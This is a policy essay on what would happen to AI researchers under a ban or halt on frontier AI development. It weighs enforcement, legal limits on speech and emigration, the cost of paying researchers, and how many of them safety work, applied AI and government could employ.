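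### Would a ban cut research to a tenth?

Scher expects a legal ban to cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law because they fear punishment, that the work would carry a stigma, and that investors would withdraw. He calls the figure informal, speculative and dependent on credible enforcement.

Open commercial research seems quite likely to fall by 90% or more in countries that enforce the ban. American toolmakers pulled their staff out of Chinese chip plants within days of the October 2022 rule. Frontier research is also expensive and needs large companies, which cannot easily hide because they have shareholders, offices and lawyers.

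The guess is much weaker for a state that breaks its own promise. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation. Soviet scientists had no reason to fear punishment for this work, because they worked for the state that had signed the treaty. A government running a secret AI project would likewise protect its staff from the law.

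A small remnant could also be large enough to matter. If effort fell in proportion to the number of researchers, 1% to 10% of 5,000 would leave 50 to 500. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, or 4% of 5,000. Two hundred people scattered across the world without chips would achieve little, but one government could bring them together. Those who carried on would include the most determined researchers, and perhaps those with a state behind them. The guess also covers only human effort, and prison and stigma would not deter AI systems that do research.

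### Plans that say less about staff

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Cappelletti also reports that several employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

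In their one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary calls for export controls and international agreements but offers nothing to the staff whose work would stop.

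Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says the ban's central provision would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six listed traits. These verbs apply more clearly to a company that has a model than to a former employee who remembers how it was made. Someone who explained a training method to a foreign firm might not have developed or possessed any system. Article VIII of the MIRI draft, by contrast, deals with teaching directly.

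The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Accounts differ on what researchers would do in the meantime. Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause of frontier research, while Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about it, describe a ban on runaway "intelligence explosions". According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would keep building larger models, slowly. A pause would idle thousands of people, whereas slow progress would let many of them keep working lawfully at the frontier, as most of them want.

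Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Their staff would then have few algorithmic secrets left to sell. But a violator could read the same methods for free, so this openness is safe only if the coalition controls chips well. This openness is nearly the opposite of the MIRI approach, which tries to keep the methods from spreading at all.

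Finke considers how an agreement should end, and for simplicity assumes that it limits only the computing used in training. Researchers could lawfully keep improving data and algorithms, so few would be idle, but Finke accepts that this work would keep AI advancing. The agreement would run for five years while a new body worked out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could also leave on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre.

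Finke does not discuss staff, but a fixed term for the agreement would affect them. A researcher might wait five years for work to resume, but would be much less likely to wait through a halt of unknown length. Companies would have a reason to keep their teams together, which would keep people away from foreign recruiters. Keeping teams together would also shorten every party's breakout time, because trained staff would be ready to restart. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing.

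### Speech, surveillance and the right to leave

A ban on publishing and teaching research is a ban on speech, and American courts might not allow it. The draft's model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open.

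They also agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it here as the only way to stop capabilities from rising under a fixed limit on computing. This is a good argument for some restriction if one accepts that a halt is needed, but it doesn't show that the restriction is workable. Nuclear secrets began inside a government project, while knowledge of AI is spread across private companies and universities, and the authors admit that this makes a ban harder.

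They take some hope from the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists accepted voluntary limits on combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on certain dangerous experiments. But those biologists could continue working in most of their field, whereas an AI halt would stop the work that leading AI researchers care about most.

Monitoring where people work and what they type could also help a government persecute them. Scher warns that, without safeguards, officials could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft proposes narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use the measures. It also argues that the present course is the greater danger to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence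 is both near and controllable by its owners. It also offers little reassurance to researchers in authoritarian countries, whose governments could cite the agreement to justify watching scientists they already distrust.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft does not forbid researchers to emigrate. The team would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", as it says the US government already does for staff of some research offices. Researchers who did banned work abroad would risk arrest. Punishing banned work rather than emigration is fairer than what the United States did to Qian Xuesen, whom it held for five years without any charge that he had helped a foreign weapons programme. But it is harder to enforce than a ban on leaving, because a researcher who never comes home has little to fear from a warrant.

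Neither Article VIII nor Article IX suspends the 60-day limit on how long foreign researchers can stay in the United States after losing their jobs, so the agency set up to stay in touch with them might first have to locate them.

Under Article VIII, the legality of research would depend on whether it would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, which is hard to know beforehand. The transformer began as a method for machine translation, and a regulator might well have approved it as work on a specific application. Under the proposal, researchers could ask the coalition's research division for a ruling, and the division could revise its categories as it learned more. Scher adds that registering plans in advance would prevent most accidental violations, but concedes that nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

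The American bill has a similar problem, with heavier consequences. One of its forbidden traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and its sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research. Reason points out that by this description the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies now run, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Because it is unclear what the bill forbids and violators could go to prison, cautious people would probably abandon much lawful work too, including safety research on capable models, and the ban would then put more experts out of work than its purpose requires.

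## Options for keeping AI researchers out of prohibited work

The people drafting AI agreements have worked out in some detail how to forbid research, but have hardly considered what the researchers would do instead. A government could use seven instruments to keep them from helping a violator. A harmful transfer of skill requires an expert who has it, a buyer who wants it, the expert's willingness to share it, a way to pass it on, and other inputs such as chips. The table shows which of these requirements each instrument mainly weakens, whom it would miss, and the basis for that judgement.

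| Instrument | Link it weakens | Whom it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid safety or civilian research | Willingness | People with a cause or a far better offer | Soviet data, by analogy |
| Pay for not working | Willingness | People who want to do research | Reasoning |
| Government or joint laboratory jobs | Willingness, passing skills on | Many foreigners and shareholders, determined spies | Data on hiring, reasoning on effect |
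| Paid cooling-off period | Skill, as it goes out of date | Anyone who talks privately | Soviet cases |
| Penalties | Willingness | People whom a violating state protects | American chip rule of 2022 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Demand, as recruiting becomes riskier | Lone sellers | Securities cases, by analogy |
| Professional norms | Willingness | People who reject the halt | Mostly reasoning |

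None of the seven keeps chips from a violator, although a whistleblower might reveal where hidden ones are.

### How the instruments would work

Paid research is the option with the best evidence, since small grants kept Soviet scientists in science. But those scientists were poor. AI staff would have to be attracted by the work itself, which needs computing power. Some AI researchers accept lower pay from an employer that gives them more resources, according to heise online, a German technology site. A halt would free many chips from training, so safety researchers could have far more computing power than they do now, if the rules let them use it for experiments.

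Paying people not to work lets their skills fade, and it is simpler because nobody has to judge research proposals. It would probably suit people near retirement, who might accept a modest retainer for reporting whenever a recruiter approached them. Younger researchers would be bored, and would lose only the payments if they took prohibited work.

An expert working in a government or international laboratory would have colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for a joint laboratory and cites an argument that one could attract technical talent to the bodies overseeing an agreement. But a laboratory full of the best researchers would also be a good place to start violating a halt, so every member government would want its own people inside.

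A cooling-off period works only if knowledge goes out of date, which would happen slowly during a successful halt. It can also start too late to prevent leaks. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that some researchers describe their team's methods to a rival while interviewing for a job there. It calls interviews the most common way technical details leak.

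AI staff have a lot to lose, so penalties should deter them more than most people. But penalties would do little to deter researchers whose own government runs the secret project. Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether crimes against humanity could include deliberately seeking superintelligence at everyone else's expense. A foreign or international court might then try someone whose own government would not, but only if it could arrest them.

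Losing company shares would be a less dramatic penalty. Anthropic's staff hold stock units, which are promises of about 1.03 billion future shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the $83 offering price, they were worth about $85 billion. A law could cancel the undelivered units of anyone who joined a banned project, though the threat would weaken if a halt made the shares nearly worthless.

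Whistleblower rewards cost little unless they succeed in exposing a secret project, and even then ten rewards of $10 million would total $100 million, a small sum for that result. The money would mean little to a rich researcher, but it could matter to the technicians and recent graduates who also work on a secret project. Scher and colleagues warn that people may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their own countries. An informant inside a hostile state may care more about a safe way out. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families.

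Norms require few resources but are hard to create on demand, and the loose talk in job interviews suggests that the norm of secrecy is weak in at least part of the industry. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly call joining a secret project a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The model is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a statement might help a nervous engineer refuse, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the halt is a mistake, and such people are probably common among those who chose to build the technology.

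### What it would cost to replace their pay

The costing below assumes a core group of 300 people earning $10 million a year each, because heise online's sources say the best researchers at OpenAI can earn more than that. For the 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies, it uses Anthropic's average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee a month, or $1.28 million a year (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The wider field of 70,000 includes those 5,000, and the costing assumes everyone else in it earns $140,910, the US median for computer and information research scientists in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column shows the cost of paying everyone that median, whatever they earned before.

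| Group | People | Full pay, per year | Half pay | Median salary for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 300 | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $42 million |
| Technical staff | 5,000 | $6.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Wider field | 70,000 | $15.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $9.9 billion |

One year of full pay would cost about 9, 20 or 47 times the $328.5 million that GAO counted in science-centre projects from 1994 to March 2001. US prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so the multiples are about half as large after adjusting for inflation.

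These sums are small compared with AI investment. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay. A year of full pay for the 5,000 would cost about 1% of that. Ten years would cost $64 billion, less than the $81 billion that Anthropic raised by going public in November 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. But investors provide this money because they expect a return, so much of it would disappear in a halt, along with the taxes it generates.

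If everyone were paid the median salary, the core group would cost $42 million a year, slightly less than the science centres' average of about $45 million. The wider field would still cost $9.9 billion, because most people in it are assumed to earn the median already. Keeping the list short is therefore the best way to save money.

The pay figures come from data, but applying them to these groups is guesswork. Anthropic's average includes staff who do no research. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and paying the 5,000 at that rate would cost $7.5 billion before salaries. Chinese pay is lower. The top packages there reach about $2.8 million a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), and ordinary frontier researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $280,000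 to $420,000), according to 华尔街见闻. The cost estimate also leaves out computing and administration.

### Why the Soviet formula does not carry over

The science centres could offer a large raise, since their daily rate was about five times the average Russian wage. Five times the median American computer scientist's salary is about $700,000, which would still cut the average Anthropic employee's pay by nearly half. Offering the 5,000 five times their current pay would cost $32 billion a year, and no government could justify that to its taxpayers.

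Governments could not make up for the fall in share values either. At the offering price, Anthropic's employees held options and stock units worth about $232.5 billion, or $44 million each on average. That total would cover full pay for all 5,000 technical staff for 36 years. It does not subtract tax or what staff must pay for their options, and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more raise the average. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. An early halt would therefore come before staff could sell most of their holdings.

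Few of these people would be poor afterwards, though. If a halt cut the share price by an illustrative 80%, the average holding would still be worth nearly $9 million. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Someone who has just lost $35 million on paper is more likely to be angry than short of money, but anger can also be a reason to help a violator.

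Former pay may be the wrong benchmark. 宁明亮Seerning argues that AI companies set pay by how much they would lose if a rival hired the person, so the premium should shrink once the race ends. If that is right, a halt would lower what lawful employers offer, and an ordinary research salary would look better than it does today. But a state that violated the halt would still be racing, and it could hire ten researchers at $10 million each for $100 million a year. A public programme would lose a bidding war for anyone willing to accept such an offer. Its money would be better spent on keeping most researchers content enough not to seek one.

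Other motives may matter more than pay. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company's offer was financially "not the best option", according to The Daily Herald's *OpenAI, Google, xAI in fierce battle for superstar AI talent*. He accepted it because OpenAI would commit people and computing to his work. His other offers were presumably generous too, so his choice is weak evidence of how researchers would respond to low pay. Family ties kept many Soviet scientists at home, and they should do the same for researchers with children at school in San Francisco or Beijing. Other researchers may mind losing status most in a halt, and a respected post in safety research could restore some of it. Belief is the hardest motive to manage, because a researcher who thinks the halt is wrong might help a violator without pay, as Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet Union.

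### How many people other employers could absorb

Safety research is the obvious place for idle AI researchers, but the field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on related work such as policy. The technical side was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, it would need about two years to add 300 people and nearly 12 years to add 5,000. One commenter thought the count was probably too low by 50% to 100%. If the starting figure were doubled, adding 5,000 people would take about nine years.

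The AI companies could move much faster. Anthropic alone shifted about 150 product engineers to security in 2026, a quarter as many people as worked in the whole technical safety field the year before. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could also keep selling access to their existing models, and the income might pay for other work. By Kabir's account, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but lost $104 billion, and it spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter. A halt would save it the cost of large training runs, but companies that could no longer improve their models would have to compete on price. These figures are not enough to tell how many staff Anthropic could afford to keep.

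People already leave frontier teams for applied AI. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's big internet companies in a year, some to start specialised firms or to bring AI into traditional industries. Recruiters there see less demand for people who train general models and much more for people who build applications. But many who moved stayed at the frontier. Of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main model team, roughly 30 joined Tencent, which a halt would also cover.

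In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 40,300 jobs for computer and information research scientists in 2024 and projected 7,900 more by 2034. At that rate, it would take more than six years to add enough jobs for 5,000 people. Many could take ordinary software jobs instead, though these would offer less of the interest and status of their old work.

Government is the slowest of these employers. LawAI, a legal research group, found that even the quick routes for hiring AI security experts into American agencies during a crisis take three to six months. Top-level security clearances can take more than a year, and only citizens can get them. Conflict-of-interest rules discourage people who hold company shares from joining. Most offers would come too late for foreign researchers facing the 60-day visa limit.

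LawAI's main proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances and whom the government could call up for short periods. LawAI designed the corps for emergencies, but it could also help during a halt by keeping the government in regular contact with people who work elsewhere. It would need a version for non-citizens.

Safety research and government could probably employ the core few hundred within about two years. They could not take 5,000 people that quickly, so most of the technical staff would have to stay with their present employers or move into applied work. Many of the 70,000 are academics and students who would not need a new employer, though some would have to change subject. These are judgements, since no country has had to find work for so many AI researchers at once.

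### Design problems

The programme would need a list of people to pay, and recruiters already have lists. A headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 said only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, and a ByteDance recruiter said the company's target list in 2024 had a few hundred names. A list of current staff would miss people who left recently. 宁明亮Seerning cites one count that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

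Governments certified the Soviet scientists, but nobody could check the certificates. For AI staff, an agency could ask for records of who had access to model weights, training code and the results of large experiments. If public money paid the salaries, employers would still have a reason to exaggerate, so inspectors should compare some of their claims with the original logs.

The reference date for that access should come before governments announce the halt, to stop people from joining a laboratory just to qualify for payments. Soros's foundation similarly used publication dates that applicants could no longer change. An earlier date would also avoid the complaint Congressman John Dingell made in 2008, when he said the auditors had raised the question of whether an American programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists, according to Bellona (2008).

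Moonlighting would be easier for AI researchers than it was for bomb designers, because AI researchers can work anywhere with a laptop. Scher notes that companies already look for secret second jobs by monitoring network activity and door-entry records. These checks might catch someone who spends 20 hours a week on another project, but they would not catch an hour's conversation about which experiments failed, which might be more useful to the violator. Full-time posts would help by leaving people less spare time than the science centres' part-time grants did.

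Permitted work may also keep forbidden skills fresh, as redirection projects could for weapons scientists. Engineers who keep existing AI models running would stay practised at managing thousands of chips, and safety researchers who train models to test a method would stay practised at training. Designing drugs with AI would do less to preserve these skills. But Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, and that requires safety research. The sensible compromise is to allow such research in monitored facilities and accept that it makes breakout somewhat quicker.

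An AI programme would also need a rule for when to stop paying. The US Energy Department relied on unverified "good-faith" reports of new jobs, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). An AI programme could use payroll or tax records to check whether someone had a stable lawful job, and reduce the payments over two or three years once they did. It should also stop certifying people on the basis of secrets that have since become public. Ending the payments suddenly would be risky, since dismissed nuclear workers in South Africa threatened to disclose what they knew. If AI systems came to do nearly all the research, most of the money would be better spent on guarding chips and model weights.
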